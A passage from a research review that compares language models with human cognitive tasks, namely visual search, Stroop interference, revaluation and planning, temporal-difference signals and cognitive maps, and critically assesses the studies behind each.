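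Burden and colleagues always included a target and asked where it was, rather than whether it was present, but the networks they tested were biased towards certain locations. In the hardest search, GPT-4o chose the top right quarter 48% of the time. After training on 1,000 examples of the search for a 2 among 5s, this bias almost disappeared in that task, and average accuracy rose from about 57% to 83%. Some of the original errors may therefore have come from this bias, though the network also improved on displays larger than any in its training.

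Another test of attention is whether it changes with the goal. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares maps of the regions a Qwen network prioritised in 2,413 natural scenes with where people looked. When the network's task was to find an object that was not there, its maps had an average correlation of 0.45 with where people looked while searching for the object, and 0.19 with where they looked while viewing the scene freely. Its maps for free viewing matched where people looked during free viewing better than where they looked during search.

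These results fit goal-driven attention more closely than a search slope does, because only the task changed, not the scene. The network may just have learned where bottles usually are, but people also use this knowledge to direct their attention. A correlation can't show whether the prioritised regions counted more towards the network's answer. Researchers could test this by suppressing the network's internal signals from those regions and checking whether it misses targets there more often than when they suppress signals from other regions.

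## Does Stroop interference show a failure of selection in language models?

The Stroop task changes the goal while the stimulus stays the same. The word GREEN in red ink calls for "red" if the instruction is to name the ink, and "green" if it is to read the word. Language models often give the word when they should give the colour. This may be a failure to select the relevant information, but a model that misunderstood the instruction would make the same error. A model that answers correctly may also have come close to giving the wrong answer.

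### Selection in the 1990 model

Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, built a small model of how people do the Stroop task. It has one pathway for ink colours and one for words, and both lead to the same two response units, "red" and "green". Each pathway has intermediate units with a bias of −4, a constant that keeps them almost inactive. Two task units represent the two instructions. The unit for ink naming adds 4 to every intermediate unit in the colour pathway, which cancels the bias. Because it adds the same amount to each unit, it carries no information about which colour is present, and the model selects a task only by making that task's pathway responsive.

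A unit's activation is the logistic function of its input x, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This curve is steep near 0 and nearly flat at −4, so the same stimulus has a much larger effect on a unit when the extra input has cancelled its bias.

Suppose the model sees GREEN in red ink and has to name the ink. After training, a colour adds 2.20 to its own intermediate unit, and a word adds about 2.63:

colour: 2.20 − 4 + 4 = 2.20, activation 0.90

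word: 2.63 − 4 = −1.37, activation 0.20

The stimulus also inhibits the other unit in each pathway, lowering its activation to about 0.10 for colour and 0 for the word. If the connections to the responses have illustrative strengths of 1.3 from the colour pathway and 2.5 from the word pathway, the ink contributes 1.3 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 1.04 in favour of "red" and the word contributes 2.5 × 0.20 = 0.50 in favour of "green", so the model answers "red". With both task units off, the ink would contribute 0.18 and the word would still contribute 0.50, so the model would answer "green".

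The conflict still slows the model's response. At each step, the model adds one tenth of the difference between the two response units to its evidence for a response, and it answers when the total reaches 1. If we ignore noise and the time the units take to settle, these strengths give the following numbers of steps.

| Instruction | Word and ink agree | Only the relevant one is present | Word and ink conflict |
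|---|---|---|---|
| Name the ink | 15 | 21 | 38 |
| Read the word | 12 | 13 | 13 |

People show the same pattern, including a smaller effect from a matching word than from a conflicting one. This model therefore shows interference even when it selects well enough to produce the right answer.

The word pathway is stronger because Cohen and colleagues trained it about ten times as often, to reflect how much more people read words than name colours. They cite an experiment by MacLeod and Dunbar that supports the role of practice. People learned to call arbitrary shapes by colour names. After one day, ink colour interfered with naming the shapes, but the shapes did not interfere with naming the ink. After 20 days of practice, it was the other way round.

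This makes it hard to use interference as a measure of selection. Doubling the word pathway's connections to the responses, from 2.5 to 5, raises the word's contribution to about 1.0, almost equal to the ink's 1.04. Weakening the bias on the word pathway from −4 to −3 does the same. The first change makes reading more practised without affecting selection, while the second makes selection worse, but the interference score would be almost identical in both cases.

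### Text versions of the tasks

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 54 open-weight language models with published human data on text versions of 13 psychological tasks. In its Stroop task, a written label replaces the ink colour, and the model has to name the label and ignore the word.

| | Networks | People |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when word and colour agree | 92.6% | 97.6% |
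| Correct when they conflict | 55.5% | 92.5% |
| Names the word when they conflict | 37.6% | 4.2% |

About 84% of the networks' mistakes on conflicting trials were cases of naming the word. The effect appeared in every family of networks. However, the nine networks with at least 27 billion parameters showed only 4.3 percentage points more interference than people, with an interval from −3.1 to 14.2, and named the word 8.9 points more often. Their interference may therefore be no larger than the human effect. Size may not be the reason, because a regression across all the networks found no reliable relationship between size and interference.

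Putting the task into text removes much of what makes it a Stroop task. There is no time pressure or reaction time, and the word and the colour no longer occupy the same place. Most importantly, the network doesn't have to name a colour, because it reads both the word and the label. In the 1990 model, the word pathway would process both, so the difference in practice between reading words and naming colours, which explains human interference, would disappear. The network has to work out which of two written words the instruction refers to, which is closer to following a rule about labels than to suppressing a habit of reading. Hou and colleagues didn't test people on the text version, so nobody knows how much interference people would show on it.

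The averages also combine different kinds of failure. If 38% of the networks always named the word and the others never did, the average would be about the same as if every network named the word on 38% of trials. In the first case, some networks would be ignoring the instruction altogether, while in the second, all of them would be following it unreliably. Good performance on agreeing trials can't distinguish these cases, because a network that only reads the word gets all of those trials right.

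The flanker results show how a small interference score can mislead. Conflicting flankers raised the networks' error rate by 12.5 percentage points and people's by 5.9, and the difference was not reliable. But only 18 of the 54 networks were reliably above chance when the flankers agreed with the central arrow, and conflicting flankers can't add many errors if a network is already guessing. Among the 18 networks above chance, interference exceeded the human value by 31.9 points.

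In the go/no-go task, the subject presses a key for one colour and withholds the response for others. People wrongly pressed on 21.4% of no-go trials, while the nine largest networks in Hou and colleagues' study made no such errors. This is probably weak evidence about the networks' self-control. People make these errors because they have a fast movement ready and a deadline to meet, whereas the networks chose between writing "PRESS" and "WITHHOLD" with no time limit.

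### Format, rule and interference

A network can get one of these tasks wrong in at least three ways. It may give no valid answer, give a valid answer under the wrong rule, or apply the right rule but be misled by the distracting information. Only the last is the kind of interference that Cohen and colleagues modelled.

Counting refusals as errors can create apparent interference where there is none. Suppose a network refuses to answer 10% of conflicting trials and 2% of agreeing ones, and gets all the others right. Its measured error rate would be 8 points higher on conflicting trials, which would look like interference.

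Achraf Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, address this with two statistical models, though their task was the Implicit Association Test, not Stroop. The network had to match a word, such as a job title, to one of two pairs. In the agreeing block the pairs were, for example, "Male + Career" and "Female + Family", and in the conflicting block the genders were swapped. The first model estimates the probability of a valid answer. The second uses only valid answers and estimates how much more often the network sorts words correctly in agreeing blocks than in conflicting ones.

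Networks gave valid answers more than 98% of the time, with no difference between blocks. Interference among the valid answers varied widely. In the career and family version, it was 8.6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for GPT-5, where the interval included zero. Each block had only 80 trials, so the figure for Claude amounts to about seven extra mistakes. Cohen and Kincaid acknowledge that training on sensitive subjects such as gender may have contributed to GPT-5's near-zero result. That result may not extend to colours or arrows.

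Format failures can't explain the Stroop result of Hou and colleagues either, because 99.97% of all responses in their study were technically valid. But neither study's validity check establishes that the network was applying the right rule, since a network applying the wrong one, such as reading the word, would also give valid answers.

The wording of the rule can matter a great deal. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) showed networks pictures of coloured words and asked, "What color is the word in this image?" The question is deliberately ambiguous, since it could refer to the ink or to the colour the word names. When the two conflicted, LLaVA named the ink colour 54.4% of the time and InstructBLIP 28.9%. BLIP-2 mentioned both colours in 31.1% of its answers, which is a sensible response to an ambiguous question.

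A clearer instruction, which told the networks to ignore the written word, made them less accurate. The researchers suggest that mentioning the word primed the networks to use it. If so, the instruction strengthened the pathway it was supposed to exclude, which is the opposite of what a task unit does in the 1990 model. This result fits Lindsay's suggestion that transformer attention resembles priming more than top-down attention, though a single change of wording is weak evidence for it.

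Networks can also fail at colour naming for reasons unrelated to the word. In *What Color Is the Text?* (2025), networks did badly even in the control condition, where nothing in the image conflicted with the ink colour. The benchmark used 59 fine-grained colour names, such as "denim" and "glaucous". Three networks scored below 12% on plain patches of colour with no text, often because they answered "blue" when the benchmark's label was "denim". Without that test, readers could have mistaken a limited vocabulary for a weakness in perception.

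### Long lists of coloured words

The study with the best controls used images, in which words have an ink colour. Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan showed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lists of coloured words and asked for every ink colour. According to PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test*, GPT-4o was right on 91% of conflicting words in lists of five, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to twenty words and fell to 24% at forty. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 gave similar results. In lists that mixed agreeing and conflicting words, accuracy on the conflicting ones fell almost to zero.

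The controls rule out most explanations other than a failure of selection. The networks read long lists of words almost perfectly, according to the study's abstract in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, and they remained excellent at naming the ink colour when it matched the word. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, adds that they were nearly perfect at naming the colours of strings of Xs. So they could identify colours and write out a long list of them, and their accuracy on lists of five words shows that they could follow the instruction. But they could not keep naming colours when there was a conflicting word to read. This is the best behavioural evidence of a selection failure in these networks.

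Stroop interference doesn't show which part of selection fails. In terms of the 1990 model, the task unit might weaken as the list goes on, or each extra word might strengthen the tendency to read. Researchers could test this by repeating the instruction halfway down the list, or by showing the same forty words in eight images of five. If the reminder restored accuracy, the instruction's effect had been weakening. If only the shorter lists helped, the number of competing words would be the more likely cause.

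Patel and colleagues also conclude, more broadly, that transformers lack an explicit mechanism for executive control, which fundamentally limits them. The data support this less well. GPT-4o performed poorly on lists of ten words, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not even at twenty. Both are transformers, so something other than the basic design strongly affects the list length at which performance starts to collapse. Patel also told Dolan that his group does not claim that language models cannot do the task, and that more training data would probably let them handle longer lists. He would consider that a skill specific to the task rather than general control.

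The researchers also found that networks that write and run code tend to solve the task perfectly. Patel considers this a way of avoiding the test, like blurring your vision so that you can't read the words. That seems right if the question is about selection, since a program that measures pixel colour never reads the word and has nothing to suppress. Reasoning in text is a harder case. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025), which covers 4,410 Stroop, flanker and related problems, reports in its title that extra computation helps. Patel dismisses written reasoning too, but people also keep themselves on task by repeating an instruction under their breath, and psychologists don't usually conclude that they lack attention.

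### Redefining a familiar word

All of the tests so far count errors, so they miss any interference too weak to change the answer. In people, reaction time reveals this weaker interference. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) uses the network's probabilities instead.

A prompt defines "doctor" as "forest", and then asks for a word related to "doctor", using only that definition. The target is "forest" and the distractor is "hospital", which fits the ordinary meaning of "doctor". A control prompt replaces "doctor" in both places with a word that has weaker associations, such as "class", but keeps the same target and distractor. For each prompt, Wang calculates

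S = ln P(target) − ln P(distractor)

and defines interference as the average S for the control prompts minus S for the conflict prompt. In this example, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct had an S of 16.64 on average for the controls and 8.03 for the conflict, so interference was 8.61. That is a very large effect. It cuts the odds in favour of "forest" by a factor of about 5,500. But even with the conflict, "forest" was still about 3,000 times as probable as "hospital", so a test that scored this choice would have found no interference at all.

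Average interference was positive in all 11 networks, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71, so a familiar word typically cut the odds by a factor of 4 to 15. Networks with instruction tuning (extra training to follow requests) had 0.74 less interference than those without it, after allowing for other differences. Larger networks also had less interference.

If the old meaning interferes the way the word pathway does in the 1990 model, stronger associations should interfere more. Wang measured their strength by asking for a word related to "doctor" with no definition in the prompt. Each extra unit of preference for "hospital" over "forest", on the same logarithmic scale, was associated with 0.11 more interference. The relationship held for arbitrary definitions ("doctor" means "forest"), words with several meanings and technical terms, but opposites ("small" means "big") showed no reliable relationship.

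The slope of 0.11 is small. If the networks simply added the old association to the new definition, the slope might be closer to 1, so they seem to suppress most of the old association. This comparison is rough, because the measured preference also reflects how common the two answers are, and that part largely cancels when Wang subtracts one prompt from the other. A tenfold difference in word frequency was separately associated with 0.65 more interference, as much as nearly six units of preference. Part of the score in any test of this kind may therefore come from the choice of words.

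### Does the new meaning survive?

The new meaning's advantage over the old one could shrink because the network partly loses the definition, or because it keeps the definition but gives extra support to the old meaning. Wang tested this in five small networks with a causal intervention. The items were opposites, so a prompt might define "small" as "big" and ask for a synonym of "small", with "tiny" as the distractor. Wang copied internal states from the control prompt into the conflict prompt at three positions: the word being defined, the target inside the definition, and the word in the later question. Copying all three restored 92–106% of the target's lost advantage, while copying the best two restored 59–89% at the same layer.

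The separate scores for the two answers suggest that the new meaning mostly survives. In Gemma-2-2B, the intervention raised the target's score by only 0.17 and lowered the distractor's by 3.72. In three other networks, the target's score fell slightly, by 1.4 to 1.8, and the distractor's fell by more. In the fifth, both fell a lot. So the conflict had not noticeably lowered the target's score in any of the five, and the familiar answer seems to have gained support instead. Interference works the same way in the 1990 model, where the ink contributes 1.04 whether or not there is a conflicting word. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a network can raise or lower all its scores together without changing any probabilities, so only the gap between two scores is meaningful.

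Wang also replaced the state at the target inside the definition with one from another item and left the other two copied states in place. Recovery fell in all 142 cases. The distractor's score still dropped, but the target's dropped much further. Weakening the old meaning is therefore not enough to restore the right answer, and the network also needs the state that carries the new meaning. However, the other item usually had a different target word, so the replacement may have removed the identity of "big" rather than its link to "small". Wang notes that distinguishing these would require a replacement with the same target.

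Some leakage from ordinary meanings may be useful. In *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times*, Prabhakaran, Grasemann and colleagues (2025) modelled the human task and chose how strongly the word influenced the response to balance speed against errors. The setting they chose let the word affect responses, which made them fast when word and colour agreed and somewhat less accurate when they conflicted. A language model may face a similar trade-off, since words in most texts have their usual meanings. But a definition is an instruction, not just evidence, so a network that treats it as uncertain will keep some of the old meaning when it shouldn't.

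### Which results are about selection

The long lists of coloured words are the most direct evidence about selection, because the same networks could name the colours, read the words and follow the instruction on short lists. The redefined words mostly show selection that works imperfectly, since the old meaning lowers the probability of the new one. The size of this effect depends partly on how strong the association is and how frequent the words are. The flanker errors of the 18 networks that passed the basic check may also reflect poor selection, though a network could pass that check by copying the flankers.

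The text Stroop result is harder to classify because the task has no ink and no less practised response. It may mainly measure whether a network identifies the word the instruction refers to, and the results for the largest networks give little reason to think that they fail at this much more than people do. The ambiguous question about the colour of a word tests interpretation, and text go/no-go hardly tests inhibition.

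A better test would separately measure the two quantities that the 1990 model distinguishes. Researchers could estimate the strength of reading from how confidently a network reads the word when asked to, then look for an internal state that differs between instructions to read the word and instructions to name the ink colour. If strengthening that state made the network answer with the word less often during ink naming, without changing its ability to name plain patches of colour, the state would be functioning as a task unit.

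## Do revaluation tasks reveal how language models plan?

The revaluation tasks of 2017 work because people can't look back at the transitions they saw a few minutes earlier, such as state 3 leading to state 5, so their choices depend on what they stored in memory. A language model such as Centaur has the whole record in its input when it answers, so its score on a revaluation task is much harder to interpret. Measuring and changing networks' internal states gives better evidence of how they plan.

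### CogEval

Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, turned the revaluation tasks into text. They wanted to know whether language models form cognitive maps, which are internal representations of how the places, people or objects in an environment are connected. CogEval is their name for four rules of test design:

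1. Define the hidden ability, in this case forming a cognitive map and planning with it.
2. Measure it with tasks that earlier research has already tied to that ability.
3. Use many versions of each task and collect repeated answers.
4. Vary the conditions, so that a statistical analysis can separate the ability from the effects of wording or setting.

The prompts described six graphs, which are sets of states joined by transitions. One was the pair of three-state paths from 2017, another was a longer version of those paths with random transitions, a third was a branching tree, and the other three consisted of densely linked clusters. The states could be numbered rooms, places in no particular order, or people with social ties. Momennejad and colleagues used sampling temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. They say they collected 30 answers per prompt and temperature from the three OpenAI networks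 and one from each of the others, though they report an average of 7.1 repetitions in their supplement.

In a typical prompt, a lobby leads to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads through room 3 to room 5, where a chest holds $10, and room 2 leads through room 4 to room 6, where a chest holds $50. For reward revaluation, the prompt adds a visit from room 3 to room 5, which now holds $100, while room 6 still holds $50. For transition revaluation, the door in room 3 now leads to room 6 and the door in room 4 to room 5. The network must then choose a room from the lobby. The best choice is room 2 before the change and room 1 after either change.

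| Network | Reward revaluation | Transition revaluation | Policy revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Davinci-003 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Claude 1 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Pythia 20B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Cohere | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Bard | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

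A perfect score is 1, and guessing between the two rooms in the sample prompts would score 0.5 on average. Six networks did better after reward changes and three did better after transition changes, so there is no consistent sign of a successor representation in the scores. The spread around the averages is large, at about 0.4 for both of GPT-4's scores. Momennejad and colleagues label these figures standard errors, but they are probably standard deviations, because the standard error for an average of 30 scores between 0 and 1 can't be above about 0.09.

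Every network did worst on policy revaluation, probably because that task used harder graphs. It needs a second choice later in the route, which the graph with two simple paths doesn't have, and the choice of graph affected performance more than any other factor in the statistical analysis, including which network was answering. A less likely explanation is that the networks plan like the learner Russek and colleagues simulated, which recomputes its long-run predictions from up-to-date transitions but still assumes its old habits.

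The revaluation prompts also have no equivalent of the human experiment's control games. The best choice changes in every revaluation condition, so a network that switched rooms whenever the prompt described a change would pass.

The route-finding tasks are more informative about what went wrong. GPT-4 scored 0.99 when the goal was one step away, 0.82 at two steps and 0.55 at three. When asked for the shortest path to a state in the next cluster of one clustered graph, it failed all 30 times at temperature 0. More than 20% of its four-step plans included a connection that did not exist. Yet the models did well when asked to list which states were connected. They also did worse on a tree of 7 states than on two parallel paths with 12, so the size of the graph wasn't the main problem. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that the models could retrieve routes already written out in the prompt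 but could not reliably build new ones from single connections.

Prompts that encouraged step-by-step reasoning had inconsistent effects. In one shortcut task, such a prompt raised GPT-4's score from 0.56 to 1.00 but lowered Davinci-003's from 0.49 to 0.09. In another, it made little difference to GPT-4's score. Explaining a standard search algorithm to GPT-4 helped at some temperatures but not others.

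### Built-in planners and newer networks

Even an agent designed to plan can fail a revaluation test. Momennejad and colleagues cite earlier research in which Dreamer v2, MuZero and PlaNet failed to adapt flexibly when experimenters changed the rewards in one part of the environment. All three systems learn a model of their environment and use it to choose actions. A textbook planner has an up-to-date model and rewards, but a trained agent may not. Failing the test is therefore poor evidence that a system has no planning mechanism.

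The networks that CogEval tested are now several generations old. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still cites their failures as evidence that language models have limited internal maps, but those failures are weak evidence about current networks. The survey's other examples may stay relevant for longer. For instance, networks trained on planetary orbits predicted the orbits accurately, but the force laws that researchers extracted from the networks did not carry over to new physics tasks. A network can therefore predict well in a familiar setting without having a model that works in new ones.

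Evidence on recent networks comes mostly from related tasks. *GROKE* (2026) tested how well Gemini 3 follows written directions on a street map represented as a graph. At the highest thinking setting, the model reached the destination on 81.6% of the easy routes, and across settings each extra percentage point of success took about 1,356 more tokens. This shows that extra reasoning helps a network navigate a graph. But the map never changed, so the test doesn't show how the network would respond if a street suddenly led somewhere else.

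Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, did change the rewards. Their networks chose repeatedly between two options whose payoffs depended on a hidden state, which switched once the network did well enough or too much time had passed. As the title indicates, the networks adapted rigidly. But because a network could try both options again after each switch, the task tests relearning rather than revaluation.

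A current reasoning model could probably solve the six-room prompts by writing out each route with the new doors or rewards and comparing their totals. That would be planning, but of the kind a person does with pencil and paper, so the result wouldn't tell us what the model had stored before it was given the question.

### When the whole history is in the prompt

A successor learner's prediction for the first state goes out of date after a transition change, but a language model need not have this problem. Transformer attention gives the model access to every earlier token when it answers, so it can combine the step from room 1 to room 3, given at the start of the prompt, with the new step from room 3 to room 6, given at the end. It can therefore pass both revaluation tests without having stored any long-run predictions.

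A language model might store such predictions anyway. Each position in the model receives information only from earlier positions, so the internal states for the original description are fixed before the model processes the change. If the state at "room 3" already includes something like "ends at the $10 chest", later text cannot correct it, and the model can only ignore or outweigh it. A model that relied on such states would do worse after a transition change, for much the same reason that a successor learner does.

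Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, found that transformers can do part of the computation in advance, even when the history is still available at the time of choice. They trained a small, three-layer transformer on many different environments. In each, it received a record of another agent's exploration, followed by its current location, and had to choose the best action. In a 5 × 5 grid, it performed almost perfectly after a single encounter with the reward, and it took shortcuts in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random choices. It stored intermediate results at the positions of the earlier experiences and retrieved them when it had to choose, a strategy that matched neither standard model-free learning nor standard model-based planning.

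If a language model did better after reward changes than after transition changes, the cause could be stale intermediate results, or it could be that the transition prompt requires the model to combine more facts. After the reward change in the six-room prompt, the model has to connect one written route, 1→3→5, with a new amount of money. After the transition change, it has to connect the step from 1 to 3 with the new step from 3 to 6, and then with the old $50. If it made each connection correctly 90% of the time and answered wrongly otherwise, it would score 90% after the reward change and 81% after the transition change, even with no stored predictions.

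Researchers could separate these explanations by moving the announcement of the change to the beginning of the prompt. The network would then process the original description with the new doors already in context, so its intermediate results need not be out of date, and the number of connections would stay the same. If the gap disappeared, that would be good evidence for stored predictions. If it remained, the difficulty would probably lie in combining the connections.

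A closer copy of the human experiment would train the original paths into the network's weights and leave them out of the prompt. But the network may then fail in a different way. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, argue that networks can use information in a prompt flexibly but often can't do the same with information learned in training. A network trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" can answer who Plato taught, but it may fail to answer who taught Aristotle. It can answer both if the sentence is in its prompt. They make the same argument about mazes. A network trained to reach one object may pass a second object many times and still fail to reach it when asked, whereas a rat that has walked past food when it wasn't hungry can go straight to it later.

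Lampinen and colleagues tested a possible remedy, a retrieval system that always finds the relevant past experience and puts it in the network's prompt. It helped on many of their tests. The same network could therefore look model-free when it has to rely on its weights but appear to plan when the experience is in its prompt. A revaluation score is hard to interpret unless the researcher says whether the relevant experience was in the prompt.

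### Value learning inside Llama

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for a learning signal inside a network. Temporal-difference learning updates a stored value Q for each action in each state, using the error

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the next state. Suppose a learner values going left at 5 because left usually leads to a state worth 5. One day it leads to a state worth 2, with no immediate reward. If γ is 1, the error is 0 + 2 − 5 = −3, and the learner lowers the value of going left.

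Llama 3 70B played a game in which it chose left or right to reach a state called Apple or Orange, then chose left or right again for a reward. It played 30 rounds in each of 100 runs, with random choices in the first seven rounds so that it saw the options. Demircan and colleagues fitted three cognitive models to its choices. Temporal-difference learning fitted best, with a negative log-likelihood of 2,729, compared with 2,864 for a version that counted only immediate rewards. A model that repeated earlier choices scored 5,745, worse than chance.

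The behavioural evidence is weaker than these totals suggest. Spread over several thousand choices, the gap between the first two models is only about one and a half percentage points in the typical probability of each choice. The comparison also left out a model-based planner, which would soon make much the same choices as a temporal-difference learner because the rewards and transitions were fixed in this version of the game.

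Demircan and colleagues also looked inside Llama by training sparse autoencoders, the tool that Sun and colleagues used on Gemma, on each of its 80 blocks. They included two other versions of the game to produce some surprises, one in which the rewards changed halfway through and one in which the transitions did. The best-matching feature in block 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error, and its activation jumped after both kinds of change. Switching the feature off made Llama play worse and less like a temporal-difference learner.

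This is a causal intervention, so the feature clearly mattered for Llama's choices, but its exact meaning is less certain. A correlation of 0.58 leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained, and a planner would also need some signal that a door now leads somewhere else. As a control, the researchers switched off the feature with the lowest correlation with the error, which didn't make Llama's choices less like those of a temporal-difference learner. But that feature may have hardly ever been active. A better control would have been a feature that was as active as the original one but unrelated to surprise.

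These mid-game changes were not revaluation tests either, because Llama kept playing from the first choice and could relearn by trial and error. Researchers could turn the same game into a revaluation test by showing Llama the changed outcomes only from the Apple and Orange states, then asking for its first choice. They could also check whether switching off the feature hurts Llama's performance more after one kind of change than after the other.

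In another task, Demircan and colleagues looked for a successor representation. Llama read a sequence of 401 place names from a random walk through a graph with three clusters of five places each. There were no rewards, and Llama only had to predict the next place. Features had correlations of up to 0.62 with the successor representation and 0.49 with the matrix of one-step transitions. The difference was larger for the learning signals, with correlations of up to 0.60 for the temporal-difference error used to learn the successor representation but only 0.18 for one-step surprise.

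Switching off the best error feature reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9% and made the clusters in its internal representations of the places less distinct. The drop in accuracy is substantial because each step of the walk went to a random one of at least four neighbours, so even perfect knowledge of the graph would give an accuracy of only about 25%.

These results show that Llama stores something about which places occur within a few steps of each other, as a successor learner would. It is less clear whether Llama learns this from prediction errors, because places that are close in the graph also appear close together in the text of a random walk. A network that blended its representation of each name with those of the names that recently appeared near it would develop similar clusters without using prediction errors. Since no transition changed during the walk, the experiment also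 couldn't show whether the stored predictions go out of date, which is what revaluation tasks were designed to detect.

More recently, *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) reported value-like signals during ordinary reasoning, in a small set of neurons that represent the expected outcome of a network's current attempt. Intervening on these neurons showed that they matter for reasoning, and the same neurons often worked across datasets and across networks fine-tuned from the same base. But planning also requires values, so finding a value signal doesn't show whether the network stored the value or computed it when needed.

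### Maps in networks trained on walks

The information a network stores may depend on what its training required. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained small GPT-2 networks on 4 × 4 grids. Each place had a random two-letter name, and a walk was written as a series of names and compass directions. The names changed with every grid, so a network had to work out the layout from the prompt instead of memorising one map in its weights.

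The first network learned only to continue random walks. The second read a walk that visited all 16 places exactly once and then had to write the shortest path between two of them. The third was a copy of the second, trained further with random walks as input.

The network trained on random walks generalised best. It predicted valid next steps on larger 5 × 5 grids with 98.3% accuracy, though this is a different task from finding shortest paths. The second network was perfect at the task it had trained on, but on 5 × 5 grids it found only 3.6% of the paths from one edge to the opposite edge, and it failed completely when the walk in the prompt had a different length. After further training on random walks, it found 78% of the edge-to-edge paths.

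Baumgartner and colleagues then tested at which layer the network trained on random walks finished building its map. One layer at a time, they erased the internal states for all past directions, such as "north", and asked the network to complete a loop back to an earlier place. For loops of 4 to 12 steps, accuracy was close to zero when they erased the directions in the early layers and 100% when they did so at layer 8 or later. By layer 8, the network had evidently combined the directions into a form it could use without them. A linear readout could also recover each place's coordinates from the states at that layer.

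The two path-finding networks showed no such sudden recovery and continued to depend on the directions throughout their 12 layers. It is a little surprising that the network trained only to wander has the map when the networks trained to plan lack it. But finding the right move around a loop is a different task from writing out a shortest path, and a network may need the directions through more layers when it has to produce a whole route. Baumgartner and colleagues say they have not explained the path-finding networks' failures mechanistically.

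The random-walk network's strategy also changed as it received more information. After two or three steps it was always right, mostly because it reversed its last move. Its accuracy fell to 71% at around 11 steps, then rose above 96% beyond 30 steps as the tendency to reverse disappeared. A test with only short walks would have shown perfect performance without revealing the map.

### Alice, Beth and Carol

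A network that assigns each place coordinates of this kind computes the relationships between places in advance, so it can compare any two without retracing the path between them. Alternatively, it could store only the individual links and combine them when a question requires it. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) tested which method large language models use.

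The experiments used 11 open-weight language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters, in 14 settings, including family trees, comparisons of age or height, company hierarchies, places north or south of each other, and gene networks. Each prompt stated two relationships among three entities and then asked about a third that followed from them. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Those with more than about ten billion parameters generally succeeded, even when made-up strings replaced the names.

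The method is to record a network's internal states for two different prompts, combine parts of both, and then ask a question while holding the combined states fixed. Consider these two prompts, in which everyone is female:

- First prompt: Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol.
- Second prompt: Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol.

Carol is Alice's granddaughter in the first prompt and her sister in the second. Qin and colleagues kept most of the states from the first prompt but replaced those for the second "has daughter" and for "Carol" with the states from the second prompt. These words are the same in both prompts, and only the text before them differs.

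If the network stores links, the replaced states contain only the link from Beth to Carol, which is the same in both prompts. Together with the first prompt's link from Alice to Beth, it makes Carol Alice's granddaughter. But if the network computes locations in advance, the state for Carol contains a location computed from the prompt in which Beth is Alice's mother. For example, the location could be a generation number that starts at 0 for Alice and rises by 1 with each daughter.

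| | Alice | Beth | Carol | Carol is Alice's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | Granddaughter |
| Second prompt | 0 | −1 | 0 | Sister |
| Combined states, if the network stores locations | 0 | 1 | 0 | Sister |
| Combined states, if the network stores links | – | – | – | Granddaughter |

The networks generally answered as if Carol were Alice's granddaughter. The same pattern appeared across the other settings and networks, so the networks seem mainly to store links and combine them when asked a question, much as a model-based planner does with one-step transitions.

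Family trees produced some clear exceptions to the links account. Qin and colleagues swapped the roles of the two prompts, taking most of the states from the prompt in which Beth is Alice's mother and the state for Carol from the one in which Carol is Alice's granddaughter. Gemma 3 27B then answered two of the four reported questions in line with the precomputed location and one in line with the links. The fourth concerned only the relationship between Beth and Carol, which is the same in both prompts, but the model's answers to it still got worse. Locations can explain this, because in the illustration Beth would be at −1 and Carol at 2, three generations apart instead of one. Llama 3.1 70B also departed from the links account in one case with the original arrangement.

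Qin and colleagues conclude that the networks may hold both kinds of information, but don't know what determines which kind a network uses. A network with the same internal states could then appear to plan on one question and to rely on stored predictions on another.

The conclusion about links has a possible gap. The published procedure replaces the states up to and including "Carol" but keeps the original prompt's state for the full stop after it. The network computed that state after reading both relationships, so the state could already contain the fact that Carol is Alice's granddaughter. If so, the experiment would give the result that the links account predicts, even though the network had combined the links in advance. Replacing the full stop's state too would settle this. The check is worth doing because, in a separate analysis, Qin and colleagues found that the networks store some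 of the information they retrieve at the tokens immediately after names.

### Changing an answer by editing a few stored items

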